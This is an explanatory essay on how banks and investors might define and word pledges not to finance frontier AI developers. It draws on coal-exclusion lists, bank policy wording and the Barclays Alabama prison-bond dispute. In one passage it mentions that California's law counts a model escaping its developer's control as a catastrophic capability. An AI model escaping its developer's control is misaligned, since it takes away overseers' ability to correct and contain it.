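California and New York use the $500 million revenue test to keep their heaviest duties off smaller companies. California's lawmakers raised the figure from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York then replaced a test based on computing with the same revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

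An investor has less reason to copy the revenue test, because it would exempt a young developer that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing. Such a developer depends on outside capital far more than a profitable company does. The test also has to be paired with a computing threshold, since many companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarket chains, take in more than $500 million a year.

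A pledge can instead cover companies that get more than a set share of their revenue from AI. Many coal pledges began with this kind of threshold. In 2015, Norway's oil fund dropped companies that got more than 30% of their revenue from coal, and by 2017 the French insurer AXA and the California State Teachers' Retirement System had set their thresholds at 50%.

Heffa Schücking runs Urgewald, a German environmental group that researches who finances coal. Schücking (2017), in *It's time for impact divesting*, counted the companies that these thresholds missed. Thirty mining companies produced more than half of the world's coal, but only 11 of them got more than half their revenue from it. An investor with a 50% threshold could still hold the other 19, and one with a 30% threshold could still hold ten of the 30. Marubeni, a Japanese trading house with businesses in many industries, was the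 world's 26th-largest developer of coal plants, with more than 5,800 megawatts planned in nine countries, but few investors would have thought of it as a coal company.

Urgewald's Global Coal Exit List is a public database that includes a company if it meets any one of three criteria: coal's share of its business, the absolute size of its coal operations, or plans to expand them. Urgewald has tightened the first two since 2017. The threshold for coal's share of revenue or power generation has fallen from 30% to 10%. The size threshold was 20 million tonnes of coal a year or 10,000 megawatts of coal-fired capacity, and is now 10 million tonnes or 5,000 megawatts (Urgewald, 2025). Any company developing new coal mines or plants is on the list, however small or diversified it is.

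Investors have also tightened their own rules. By 2024, AXA had lowered its coal threshold for excluding companies from 50% to 15%, and the Norwegian pension company KLP excluded companies above 5%, according to Urgewald's *The 2024 Global Coal Exit List* (2024). Norway's oil fund still used a 30% threshold. In October 2026, 717 financial institutions were using the Global Coal Exit List, which covered more than 1,500 parent companies, according to Urgewald's *The Global Coal Exit List 2026* (2026).

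The conglomerate problem is worse in AI than it was in coal. A company with $400 billion in yearly revenue could sell $16.3 billion of AI in a year, as much as Anthropic sold in the first half of 2026, and still fall below even KLP's strict 5% threshold, because AI would make up about 4% of its revenue. AI's share of revenue is also harder to measure. A mining company can weigh its coal, but when a language model writes part of a search page and an advertiser pays for a link beside it, nobody can say how much of the payment is AI revenue.

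The other two coal criteria carry over better. A computing threshold can replace the tonnage test, because it depends on how large a model a company trains, regardless of what else the company sells. The expansion test has a partial equivalent in the American definition of a frontier developer, which includes a company that has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough computing. A drafter could also include companies that have only announced plans to train such a model. This would mainly affect newcomers raising money to build their first frontier model, since most established developers would already be covered.

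### Capability and conduct

Computing is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, and a pledge could refer to those capabilities directly. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Commission can designate a model on this basis even if it falls below the computing threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's size, training data, and kinds of input and output.

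This definition compares developers with one another, so investors never need to update a numerical threshold. But a developer that stopped improving its models would no longer be covered once its rivals overtook it, even though its models would be as dangerous as before.

Investors writing a pledge about catastrophic risk might prefer a fixed standard, such as the one in California's law. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An investor could refuse to fund companies whose models can do these things.

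It is hard to find out which models have dangerous capabilities. Large developers in California set their own thresholds for these capabilities, test their own models and publish summaries of the results. They may remove trade secrets and security details before publishing. A bank that relied on these summaries would penalize the companies that test thoroughly and report honestly.

Under a conduct test, a pledge covers developers based on how they behave. For example, an investor might refuse to fund any frontier developer that has not published a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. In 2026 that would exclude hardly any developers. The California legislature found that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, and state law now requires large developers to publish them.

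Outside audits are a more demanding criterion. California's bill would have required them from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement. Developers must still disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, which an investor can check. The investor would have to define an audit, because otherwise a brief outside test of one model could count.

Whether a company has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is simpler to verify. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign it. Refusing does not break the law, since a company may show that it complies another way. A pledge could also depend on an official finding. For example, New York's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and a pledge could exclude any company that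 loses such a case. This test would be objective but probably very slow.

The choice between these tests depends on what the pledge is for. A developer excluded by a conduct test can regain access to capital by changing its practices, while one excluded by a computing threshold can do so only if it stops training large models. An investor who thinks frontier development is too dangerous under any safeguards would want the computing threshold, and one who wants better safeguards would add a conduct test to it.

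### Five companies

The table applies each test to three named companies and two typical ones. "Yes" means that the pledge would cover the company.

| Test | Anthropic | Alphabet | SpaceX | Cloud company that only rents out computing | Chinese developer of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named on a list of developers from 2025 | Yes | Yes | No, the list would name xAI | No | Only if the author included Chinese companies |
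| Trained a model with over 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes, if parents count | Yes, if parents count | No | Uncertain |
| Trained a model with over 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes, if parents count | Yes, if parents count | No | Probably |
| Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Yes | Yes, if parents count | Yes, if parents count | No | Uncertain |
| Over 30% of revenue from AI | Yes | Probably not | Depends on what counts as AI revenue | Yes, if its customers are mostly AI developers | Yes, unless it belongs to a larger group |
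| Trains models that match the most advanced | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| Has no published safety framework | No | No | No, if it obeys California law | Yes, unless the pledge exempts companies that train no models | Varies |

The revenue-share test is the worst at identifying AI developers. It would cover a company that owns data centers but has never trained a model, and it probably wouldn't cover Alphabet.

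The American definition also leaves out parent companies such as Alphabet and SpaceX. It defines a frontier developer as the person, which can be a company, that trained the model. Google trains the models, but investors buy the shares of its parent, Alphabet. California counts affiliates' revenue when it measures a developer's size, but it does not make the affiliates frontier developers. A drafter who borrows the definition should add parent companies to it.

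The Chinese developer is the hardest to classify. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes the computing used to train them easier to estimate. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters in use at any moment by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion such parameters and 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the American one. The estimate leaves out later reinforcement learning, which counts under the American laws and may be substantial.

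A developer that releases its model as open source can still fall under the European definition. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, as the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows. A pledge aimed at the largest American developers can use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. A threshold of 10^25 is safer for a pledge that also covers the leading Chinese developers, though it will bring in some smaller companies elsewhere. The European Commission uses a much lower threshold of 10^23 in its guidelines to identify general-purpose models of any kind, and this would be far too broad for a pledge about frontier developers.

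The workable solution for most institutions is probably to define the covered companies by a computing threshold and keep a list of those that currently meet it. Staff who approve loans would use the list, and the people who update it would use the threshold to decide which companies to add.

### Chip makers and data-centre owners

None of the definitions based on training covers a company that sells chips to Anthropic or owns the building where the chips run. Urgewald faced the same problem with coal. Its first list had more than 200 service companies, including Aurizon, Australia's largest coal transporter, and Harbin Electric, a Chinese manufacturer of coal plants. Schücking argued that new coal regions could not open without railways, and that equipment makers often helped the plants get financing.

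Both arguments apply to AI. Frontier training depends on advanced chips, and suppliers also help with financing, as Broadcom did when it guaranteed debt for Anthropic's chips. A bank that refused to lend to Anthropic but lent to Broadcom would still indirectly support the arrangement.

For service companies, Urgewald proposed a threshold of 30% of revenue from coal. A share of revenue from AI chips would be a poor equivalent, because hospitals and universities use those chips too. A drafter could instead count only revenue from frontier developers. That revenue is hard to measure, because chip makers sell many of their chips to cloud companies, which rent them to developers, and the chip maker's accounts record only the sale to the cloud company.

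Data-centre owners are easier to classify because a large site may have only one main tenant. A pledge could cover any owner that leases more than half its capacity to a frontier developer. It would then include the Texas site planned for Anthropic and leave out a landlord with hundreds of small customers. (Many sites belong to special-purpose vehicles, which need a clause of their own.)

Including chip makers would make a pledge much more costly for an investor. Nvidia is one of the largest companies in most share indices, and it sells to the whole industry. A drafter who leaves it out should say so, because the public may assume that a pledge about AI developers also covers their chip suppliers.

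### Whether a portfolio can avoid AI

Some investors doubt that anyone can apply such a definition, because AI is now part of so much of the economy. Aylward (2026), in *Can investors with ethical considerations really avoid AI?*, writes that some people want to screen AI out of their portfolios and that public opinion is turning against it. Aylward cites a British government survey in which 44% of people expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The headline above the article describes avoiding AI as "complicated".

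An investor who tried to exclude every company that makes, supplies or uses AI would have very little left to buy. Caldecott found that seven companies make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index: Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX. The investor would also have to exclude the banks, retailers and drug companies that use AI, and the utilities that sell power to data centres.

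The objection defeats a pledge to avoid AI, but a pledge to avoid only frontier developers is much less demanding. A definition based on training would cover Alphabet and SpaceX but not Broadcom, which designs chips. Whether it covered Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would depend on how much computing they had put into their own models. The length of the list would be no great obstacle, since hundreds of institutions work with the coal list of more than 1,500 parent companies, and a list of frontier developers would be a small fraction of that length.

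Cost is a more serious difficulty. A pension fund that excludes Alphabet gives up one of the world's largest companies, and its returns may differ noticeably from the market's. The fund can truthfully promise its members not to own frontier developers, but their portfolio would still be exposed to AI, because the remaining companies would gain or lose as the technology spreads.

A bank, by contrast, doesn't have to lend to every large company or sell every company's shares, and it examines each borrower or issuer before agreeing to a deal. It can check the company against a definition then, without rearranging a portfolio.

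## Whether a promise not to lend covers the sale of shares and bonds

Whether a bank's pledge covers the sale of shares and bonds depends on its wording. A bank that promises not to lend to Anthropic can still sell Anthropic's shares and bonds to investors, because arranging a sale is not making a loan. If it promises not to "finance" Anthropic, most people will assume that it has given up both. They are probably right, but "finance" has no fixed meaning in banking, and a bank that wants to keep its underwriting fees can argue that the pledge doesn't cover underwriting.

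### What each verb covers

The table gives a plain reading of six phrases for a bank that hasn't defined its terms.

| The bank promises not to... | Loans and credit facilities | Underwriting new shares or bonds | Advice on a merger | Buying the company's shares for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lend" | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| have "credit exposure" | Covered while the bank holds them | Only bonds it fails to resell | Not covered | Not covered |
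| "finance" | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear | New shares only |
| "provide capital" | Covered | Unclear | Not covered | New shares only |
| "provide financial services" | Covered | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered |
| "facilitate" fundraising | Probably covered | Covered | Only if the merger raises money | Unclear |

Credit exposure is the amount a bank would lose if a borrower failed to repay. A promise to reduce it applies to what the bank holds on the day it measures its exposure, so a bank could make a loan in March, sell it to a fund in June and report no exposure in December. Shares create no credit exposure, since a company doesn't have to repay its shareholders.

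"Provide capital" is the hardest phrase to apply to a bank. In a firm-commitment offering, the banks pay the company on closing day, but they can argue that they are passing on money investors have already agreed to pay. Both readings are reasonable, so a bank has good reason to avoid the phrase. It suits a pension fund better, because it clearly covers buying new shares but not buying existing ones from another investor.

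"Financial services" is much broader than lending. The term covers loans, underwriting, advice and the accounts a developer uses to pay its staff. But it may not cover a bank's own investments, because a bank that buys a developer's shares in the market isn't providing the developer with a service.

"Facilitate" means helping other people's money reach the company, so it describes underwriting better than lending. Banks use the word when they promise money for popular causes. JPMorgan Chase (2020), for instance, undertook to "facilitate $200 billion" that year for climate action and development. A bank that counts bond sales towards such a target can hardly argue that they fall outside a promise to exclude a company.

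### The wording of real policies

Banks have had the most practice writing exclusions for coal and Arctic oil. Barclays' older phrase below comes from Barclays (2018) and its newer one from its *Climate Change Statement* (2025). The wording from ANZ, an Australian bank, is in *Coal divestment*, a list kept by the energy research institute IEEFA, and Goldman Sachs's is in ArcticToday's *Citing climate change, Goldman Sachs rules out new Arctic oil financing*. The others come from JPMorgan's 2020 announcement, Standard Chartered's *Thermal coal* (2024) and HSBC's *We're phasing out coal financing*.

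| Bank and subject | Words used | Is underwriting covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays, coal, 2018 | "reduce credit exposure" | No |
| ANZ, coal | "directly finance" new plants; let "direct lending" run off | Doubtful |
| JPMorgan, Arctic oil and gas, 2020 | "project financing or other forms of asset-specific financing" | Only if the securities pay for a particular project |
| Goldman Sachs, Arctic oil, 2019 | "any financing transaction that directly supports" new projects | Yes, if the money is for such a project |
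| JPMorgan, coal miners, 2020 | "lending, capital markets or advisory services" | Yes |
| HSBC, coal | "arranging or underwriting of capital markets transactions" | Yes |
| Barclays, fossil fuels, 2025 | "underwriting, arranging and/or distribution of debt or equity" | Yes |
| Standard Chartered, coal, 2024 | "new financial services" | Yes |

The large American banks first promised to reduce their credit exposure to coal mining companies. JPMorgan did so after Bank of America, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo, according to the campaign group Rainforest Action Network. The group later complained, in *Goldman Sachs Adopts Strongest Fossil Finance Policy by a Major U.S. Bank* (2019), that these promises restricted only lending and ignored the money that the same banks raised for coal companies by selling the companies' shares and bonds. It praised Goldman for including this underwriting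 in its policy.

Argus Media's *Australian bank ANZ to exit all coal lending by 2030* reports that Westpac, another Australian bank, pledged that from 2030 it would neither lend to thermal coal mining nor invest in it. A bank could keep both promises and still sell a coal company's bonds to other investors.

JPMorgan set out a broad restriction and a narrow one in the same announcement. It would stop providing loans, share and bond sales, and advice to companies that earned most of their revenue from mining coal. For oil companies drilling in the Arctic, it ruled out only finance for that drilling, so it could still underwrite their ordinary bonds. Since JPMorgan evidently knew how to write the broader clause, a reader can fairly take the narrower one as deliberate. In its *Environmental and Social Policy Framework*, JPMorgan also listed share offerings, debt offerings, private placements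 and advisory work separately, and refused "lending, capital markets or advisory services" to clients where it found evidence of forced or child labour.

The coal clause set a separate deadline of 2024 for phasing out "remaining credit exposure". A bank can stop arranging new bond sales immediately, but it usually has to wait for existing loans to fall due. A pledge that covers both activities may therefore need a separate deadline for each.

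HSBC and Barclays instead kept the ordinary word "financing" in their promises and defined it elsewhere, HSBC in a footnote and Barclays in a table at the end. Besides underwriting, Barclays' definition includes trade and working capital finance, which pays for a company's day-to-day business. It excludes securities that the bank trades or places in the secondary market, and rescues of distressed companies, such as swapping their debt for shares. Defining the word separately keeps the promises short, but anyone who quotes a promise without the definition leaves out that it covers underwriting.

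The word "direct" is best avoided because most people would take "direct financing" to mean the bank's own money, while Barclays defines it as financing that the bank knows is for a particular project. Under that definition, a bond sale for one pipeline is direct financing, but a loan that the borrower can spend on anything is not.

Several of these promises no longer bind the banks that wrote them. *Banking on Climate Chaos* (2026), a yearly count of bank finance for fossil fuels by a coalition of environmental groups, reports that JPMorgan and Goldman have replaced their coal and Arctic exclusions with case-by-case reviews. Goldman "no longer commits to generally forgo" dedicated finance for Arctic oil projects, according to *Director Voting Research Note Goldman Sachs* (2026). The banks' old clauses are still useful as models of wording.

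### Barclays and the Alabama prisons

The clearest public dispute over a promise not to "finance" was about private prisons. In 2019 Barclays, under pressure from Democrats in Washington and prison-reform activists, joined Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo in saying it would no longer provide new financing to private prison companies. It also said it would let an existing credit facility expire. Bloomberg's *Barclays Bond Deal Shows Limits to Vow on Financing Prison Firms* reports those statements and quotes how the bank summarized the promise two years later, "not to finance private prison companies". Neither version mentions underwriting or limits the promise to loans.

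In April 2021 Bloomberg revealed that Barclays was about to lead the sale of $634 million of bonds for two new prisons in Alabama. CoreCivic, a large private prison company, would own the buildings. According to Chandler's *Underwriter withdraws from Alabama prison lease project*, Alabama's Department of Corrections would rent and run them, with about 3,500 prisoners in each.

Barclays would not have lent any money under the plan. CoreCivic was going to raise the bond money through a company it wholly owned, Government Real Estate Solutions of Alabama Holdings. A Wisconsin agency that lets others use its access to the municipal bond market would issue the bonds, and Alabama's rent would repay the investors. Besides the bonds, the $927 million plan included $215.6 million of debt that CoreCivic might place privately, which leaves about $77 million for CoreCivic to put in itself.

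Barclays defended its role by arguing about who its customer was. It said it had worked "at the direction of the State of Alabama", and that the state would lease and operate the prisons for the entire term of the financing. It did not argue that selling bonds isn't financing and is therefore outside its promise not to finance prison companies.

This argument had some merit. Investors were relying on Alabama's rent, and the state had a pressing reason to want new prisons, since the US Justice Department had sued it in December 2020 for failing to protect male prisoners from violence. But the bond prospectus named CoreCivic, a private prison company, as the project's sponsor, and its chief executive, Damon Hininger, presented the deal to investors with Barclays' bankers. CoreCivic would have owned the two prisons that Barclays had helped finance.

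An opinion column reproduced by Bond Case Briefs (2021) accused Barclays of trying to "thread the needle between lending and underwriting". But in its published statements, Barclays used "finance" to include underwriting. In the first, it said that it had worked with the state "to finance the procurement" of the prisons, and in the last, it called the bond sale a "transaction intended to provide financing for correctional facilities".

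Its critics read the promise the same way. Activists and investors said the deal was "in direct conflict" with the promise, Banking Dive (2021) reported. The American Sustainable Business Council, which Barclays had joined in the year of the pledge, expelled the bank and refunded its dues, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Kicked Out of Business Group Over Prison-Bond Work* (2021). The public part of the bond sale also shrank, which usually means the banks are having trouble finding buyers.

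Barclays withdrew on 19 April, saying it had aimed to help the state improve its prisons and would keep reviewing its policies in light of the feedback. KeyBanc, another underwriter, also resigned. Bloomberg's *Barclays Drops Prison Bond Deal at Last Minute After Furor* calls such a late exit highly unusual. CoreCivic's spokesperson said the activists were in effect arguing for older prisons with worse conditions, and Alabama said it would go ahead anyway, as The Bond Buyer's *Alabama vows to move ahead on prison project after Barclays drops out* reports.

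The public will probably read "finance" to include underwriting, whatever the bank's lawyers think, so a bank that means only loans should say so. A pledge should also make clear which companies it covers. This one was about private prison companies, but the deal ran through a subsidiary with a state government as its tenant. The separate companies that borrow for AI chips and data centres raise the same problem.

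### The case for treating underwriting differently

Some banks treat lending and underwriting differently in their emissions targets. Sierra Club's *Capital Markets* (2023) found that Citi, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley counted only lending towards their targets for cutting emissions, while JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo also counted underwriting. Banks that include underwriting in their emissions accounts commonly give it less weight than lending.

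The first argument for treating share and bond sales differently from loans is that the money comes from investors rather than the bank. Anthropic's investors decided for themselves that the shares were worth $83 each, paid for them, and take the loss if the price falls. By this argument, a bank that refuses to sell them shares is applying its own ethical judgment to other people's savings.

An underwriting bank is also involved only briefly. Anthropic's underwriters were at risk for two days, whereas the banks in its $15 billion credit facility are committed for five years. A lender can attach conditions to its money during that time and can refuse to renew the loan. An underwriter has little influence over the company once the sale has closed.

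Finally, a bank can say that it acts as an agent. Like an estate agent selling a house, it finds buyers for a fee but doesn't put up the money itself.

The comparison with an estate agent fails for a firm commitment like Anthropic's, because the bank buys the securities and an estate agent never buys the house. It fits better when a bank promises only its best efforts to find buyers, or introduces a company to a few investors in a private placement, because the bank may then never own the securities.

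The point about time is accurate, but it concerns the bank's risk, not what the company gets. Anthropic must repay anything it draws from its credit facility, but it can keep the money it raises by selling shares. Lending also doesn't always leave a bank's money with a company for long, since banks count a revolving credit facility as lending even if the company never draws on it.

Bonds raise a further difficulty because companies often use them to repay banks, as SpaceX planned to do with its bridge loan. Suppose a bank had supplied $2 billion of a similar loan and then promised to stop lending to the company. Without breaking its promise, it could help sell the bonds, collect a fee, get its $2 billion back and report that its lending had fallen to zero. The company would owe as much as before, but to bondholders instead of the bank.

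The remaining argument, about other people's money, is the hardest to answer. Sierra Club replies that underwriters are gatekeepers, since they advise the company, hold the important information about it and market its securities. Adele Shraiman, a campaigner at Sierra Club, told Common Dreams that "without banks, fossil fuel companies cannot raise money through capital markets". Her claim is too strong for AI developers, which have raised enormous sums from venture investors and suppliers without an underwriter. But even though investors supplied the money, Anthropic could hardly have sold 980 million shares to funds and individuals around the world in one night without banks to collect the orders.

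The World Resources Institute's *Unloading Coal Exposure* seems to strike about the right balance by separating a bank's own investments in coal from services such as underwriting, while adding that the services "support the coal sector, too".

Much of the disagreement is about the purpose of a pledge. A bank that wants to protect itself from losses has good reason to treat underwriting differently from lending, because it passes most of the underwriting risk to investors within days. That reason doesn't apply if the bank's aim is to avoid helping build frontier AI, since the developer can buy the same chips with money from a share sale or a loan. A pledge based on the danger of the technology should therefore cover both lending and underwriting, or the bank should explain why it doesn't.

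A pledge that covers both lending and underwriting need not require a new system of checks. Goldman Sachs' *Process and Scope* describes an assessment of environmental and social risks that applies whether the bank acts as adviser, underwriter or investor. A bank that already screens its underwriting this way could add a list of AI developers to those checks.

### How much a lending pledge leaves out

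A promise not to lend would leave out a little under half of the financing that banks provide to fossil-fuel companies. The 65 largest banks provided $906 billion in 2025, according to Banking on Climate Chaos, which describes the split between loans and bond underwriting as fairly even. The report gives the yearly change in each type of finance in dollars and as a percentage, so the amounts can be calculated. Term loans (loans of a fixed sum for a fixed time), for example, rose by $53 billion, or 38.8%, from about $137 billion to about $190 billion.

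| Type of finance, 2025 | Approximate amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Term loans | $190 billion | 21% |
| Revolving credit facilities | $311 billion | 34% |
| **All lending** | **$501 billion** | **55%** |
| Bond underwriting | $387 billion | 43% |
| Share underwriting | $16 billion | 2% |
| **All underwriting** | **$403 billion** | **45%** |

These amounts could be off by several billion dollars because the published changes are rounded, but they add up to within $3 billion of the total.

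Banking on Climate Chaos says that banks have steadily moved towards underwriting since 2022, when loans were a clear majority, and that this "conveniently avoids policy scrutiny". The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, since companies also choose between loans and bonds based on which is cheaper. The shift also seems to have paused in 2025, when lending grew by about 10% and underwriting by about 6%.

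The split between lending and underwriting also depends on how one counts revolving credit facilities. The coalition credits banks with the full size of a facility each time they sign, renew or amend it, even if the company never draws on it. Some banks object that an undrawn facility is only a commitment and shouldn't count. But without these facilities, underwriting makes up about two-thirds of what remains, so a bank that makes this objection would have trouble arguing that underwriting is a side issue.

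When a company repays a bridge loan with bonds, the loan adds to one column and the bonds add to the other. The totals therefore measure how much business banks did with these companies, which is more than the new money the companies had to spend.

Underwriting can make up a much larger share of financing at the big American banks. The Sierra Club found that between 2016 and 2022, the six largest provided $433.8 billion to 30 of the top companies expanding fossil-fuel production, and that $266 billion of it, or 61%, came from underwriting. A promise not to lend would not have affected most of this financing. All six do a lot of business in the markets where AI developers raise money, and four of them led Anthropic's share sale.

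The difference would be greater still for a developer like Anthropic. Oil and coal companies rarely sell new shares, so share sales made up only about 2% of banks' fossil-fuel finance in 2025. Anthropic's public offering raised more than five times the size of its credit facility, so underwriting made up 84% of the two deals combined. That share may fall as the company borrows more, but it may well borrow by issuing bonds, which banks also underwrite.

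### A bank that lends nothing

Suppose a bank refuses all loans to Anthropic but handles 10% of its share offering, the same portion that JPMorgan and Citigroup each handled. The bank agrees to buy 98 million shares at $83 each and resells them to investors. Two days later, it has helped raise $8.1 billion without lending Anthropic anything.

About $7.9 billion of this goes to Anthropic after fees. Nearly $200 million goes to the co-founders for their own shares. If the bank earns fees at the average rate for the offering, it makes about $55 million.

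A promise not to lend stops the smaller and much less profitable of the two transactions. If the bank took a 10% share of Anthropic's credit facility, it would commit to lending up to $1.5 billion. If Anthropic drew all of it and had the lowest investment-grade rating, the bank's margin would be about $19 million a year.

At the end of the year, the bank can truthfully report no loans and no credit exposure to Anthropic. It would have kept a promise worded like Barclays' of 2018, but broken one that used HSBC's definition of finance or Standard Chartered's "financial services". The method in Banking on Climate Chaos, which uses a bank's actual share of a deal when it is known, would count the bank's part in the share sale the same as an $8.1 billion loan.

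Anthropic might still have raised the $8.1 billion if the bank had refused, because investors wanted far more shares than were on offer and 21 other banks were selling them. The same is true of a loan that another bank would have made, so this is no reason for a promise to cover loans but not share sales.

### Three model sentences

In each of these sentences, "covered company" stands for whatever definition the pledge uses. The narrowest covers only loans:

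> The bank will not make, renew or increase any loan or credit facility to a covered company.

A promise not to lend to an AI developer still permits the bank to underwrite the company's shares and bonds, including bonds sold to repay the bank's own earlier loans. The bank may also advise the company, introduce it to private investors and buy its shares. A bank that chooses this wording should state next to it that underwriting will continue. Otherwise newspapers will probably report that the bank has stopped financing AI developers, and it will face the same complaint as Barclays when its name appears on a prospectus.

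A broader sentence covers the ways in which a bank helps a company raise new money:

> The bank will not lend to a covered company, or arrange, underwrite or distribute any new issue of its shares, bonds, convertible notes or other securities, whether public or private.

The sentence includes "arrange" because "underwrite" alone would not cover a best-efforts sale or a private placement in which the bank never buys the securities. It includes "distribute" to cover a bank that sells part of an issue to its clients without leading the deal. It names convertible notes so that nobody has to decide whether they count as debt or shares.

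The bank may still advise on a merger such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI. It may hold the company's shares, trade them for clients and run the company's accounts. It may also help a founder sell existing shares after the IPO, since the company receives nothing from such a sale. It couldn't take part in an offering like Anthropic's, because most of the shares were new, even though some belonged to the founders. This is probably the best of the three for a bank that wants to stop helping developers raise money.

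The broadest sentence ends almost the whole relationship:

> The bank will not provide any financial service to a covered company, including lending, underwriting and advice, and will not buy its securities for the bank's own account.

The final clause is there because buying shares may not count as a service to the company. The bank may still carry out its clients' orders to buy and sell existing shares, since that is a service to the client, and funds it manages for clients may still hold them. But it would have to close the accounts the company uses to pay staff and suppliers. That would cause the company some trouble without cutting off any capital, so most drafters will want to add "other than deposit accounts and payments".

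## Clauses on purpose, affiliates, existing contracts and index funds

After a bank decides whether to give up lending, underwriting or both, it still has to decide how its pledge treats the purpose of the money, the borrower's affiliates and contracts the bank has already signed. Pension funds also have to deal with indexes, which can bring a developer's shares into their portfolios within weeks of the developer's listing.

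### Project finance and general corporate purposes

Many oil and coal policies ban finance only for a stated purpose. HSBC's *Our energy policy to support net zero transition* rules out new loans and capital-markets finance "for the specific purpose of" projects in new oil and gas fields. The bank still finances and advises energy companies "at the corporate level" if their transition plans fit its climate targets. An oil company with an acceptable plan can therefore borrow from HSBC for general corporate purposes and spend the money on a new field. Lloyds also ended only direct financing of new fields, which Argus Media describes as project finance and reserve-based lending (loans secured on oil still in the ground).

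JPMorgan's Arctic clause left the same gap. According to GlobalCapital's *Banks’ ESG policies hide more than they reveal*, a bank that leads a bond issue for a company drilling there "is still financing the Arctic drilling, just through a different instrument".

Banks adopted project bans much more readily than company bans. In 2022 the campaign group ShareAction found that the number of European banks restricting finance for new oil and gas fields had doubled in eight months, but that few would restrict finance for the companies developing them (The National, *European banks have loopholes to keep financing coal, study finds*, 2022). The campaign group BankTrack says corporate loans and underwriting now make up most of the finance banks provide for coal, and its report *Coal havens* describes financiers replacing project finance with corporate finance. The bans may have caused some of that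 shift, but general borrowing is also simpler for a large company to arrange.

A project ban would do even less to a frontier developer. A bank that promised never to finance "the training of frontier models" would hardly have to turn anything down, because developers raise money for the whole company rather than for each model, and then spend it on chips, staff and electricity. Such a ban would not cover SpaceX's bond sale, for example, because the proceeds are for general corporate purposes.

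But a ban on company-level finance misses much of the borrowing for AI, which is project finance where the borrower is a data-centre owner or a chip-leasing vehicle that trains no models. A pledge about AI therefore needs to cover finance to the developer for any purpose and finance to the projects that serve it.

A bank might still want a purpose clause for conglomerates, so that it can refuse SpaceX's general borrowing but finance a satellite. If SpaceX would have bought the satellite anyway, a $500 million satellite loan leaves it with $500 million more to spend on chips. The exception is defensible if the bank's aim is to avoid being associated with AI finance, but it does little to keep money away from AI.

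### Parents, subsidiaries and data-centre vehicles

Pledges usually extend to a company's subsidiaries, which are companies it controls, normally by owning more than half the shares. Such a pledge may not cover Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to build and own the site, at a cost of about $27 billion. Meta (2025) announced that the funds would own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%.

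The joint venture, known as Beignet, issued the bonds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute* (2025). Morgan Stanley was the only bookrunner and also Meta's financial adviser on the deal.

Although Meta did not issue the bonds, investors depend on it for repayment. It will rent the entire site under initial four-year leases, with options to extend. If it leaves within the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the joint venture for a fall in the site's value, up to a cap. Fortune attributes the bonds' A+ credit rating to this backing. Meta also contributed land and unfinished buildings to the joint venture and received about $3 billion in cash from it at the start. Yet a bank that had promised not to finance "Meta and its subsidiaries" could have sold all the bonds without breaking its promise, because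 a 20% stake doesn't make the joint venture a subsidiary.

This structure is common. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a typical deal in which a technology company holds a minority stake, signs long leases and gives guarantees, and calls the result "shadow borrowing". Coal policies had a similar gap. According to BankTrack's *French banks haven't turned their backs on coal*, French banks' policies did not cover stakes of less than 50% in a coal project.

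Lowering the ownership threshold to 20% would cover Hyperion but not the vehicles that serve Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies the borrower in the $35 billion chip deal as AI XPV Platform, a separate company that leases the chips to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic apparently owns no part of that company. A clause on developer-guaranteed debt would not cover this deal either, because the guarantor is Broadcom.

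Anthropic is further removed from the borrowing that funds its data centres. Epoch AI identified five project companies that had raised $15.2 billion between them to build sites for Anthropic's use. The data-centre developers TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 each sponsor one of the five projects. The project companies rent the finished buildings to Fluidstack, a computing company, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. A lender checking the project companies' leases might not find Anthropic named in them.

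The better test is who pays the borrower. A pledge can cover any borrower that expects to get more than half its income from a covered company, directly or through another tenant. The table applies the possible tests to three of these borrowers, assuming the pledge covers Meta and Anthropic.

| Test for covering the borrower | Hyperion joint venture | AI XPV Platform | TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site |
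|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns more than half | No | Apparently not | No |
| Developer owns at least 20% | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Developer gives a guarantee | Yes, on the site's value | No, Broadcom does | No, Google does |
| Developer pays most of the income directly | Yes | Yes | No, Fluidstack does |
| Developer pays most of it, directly or through a tenant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

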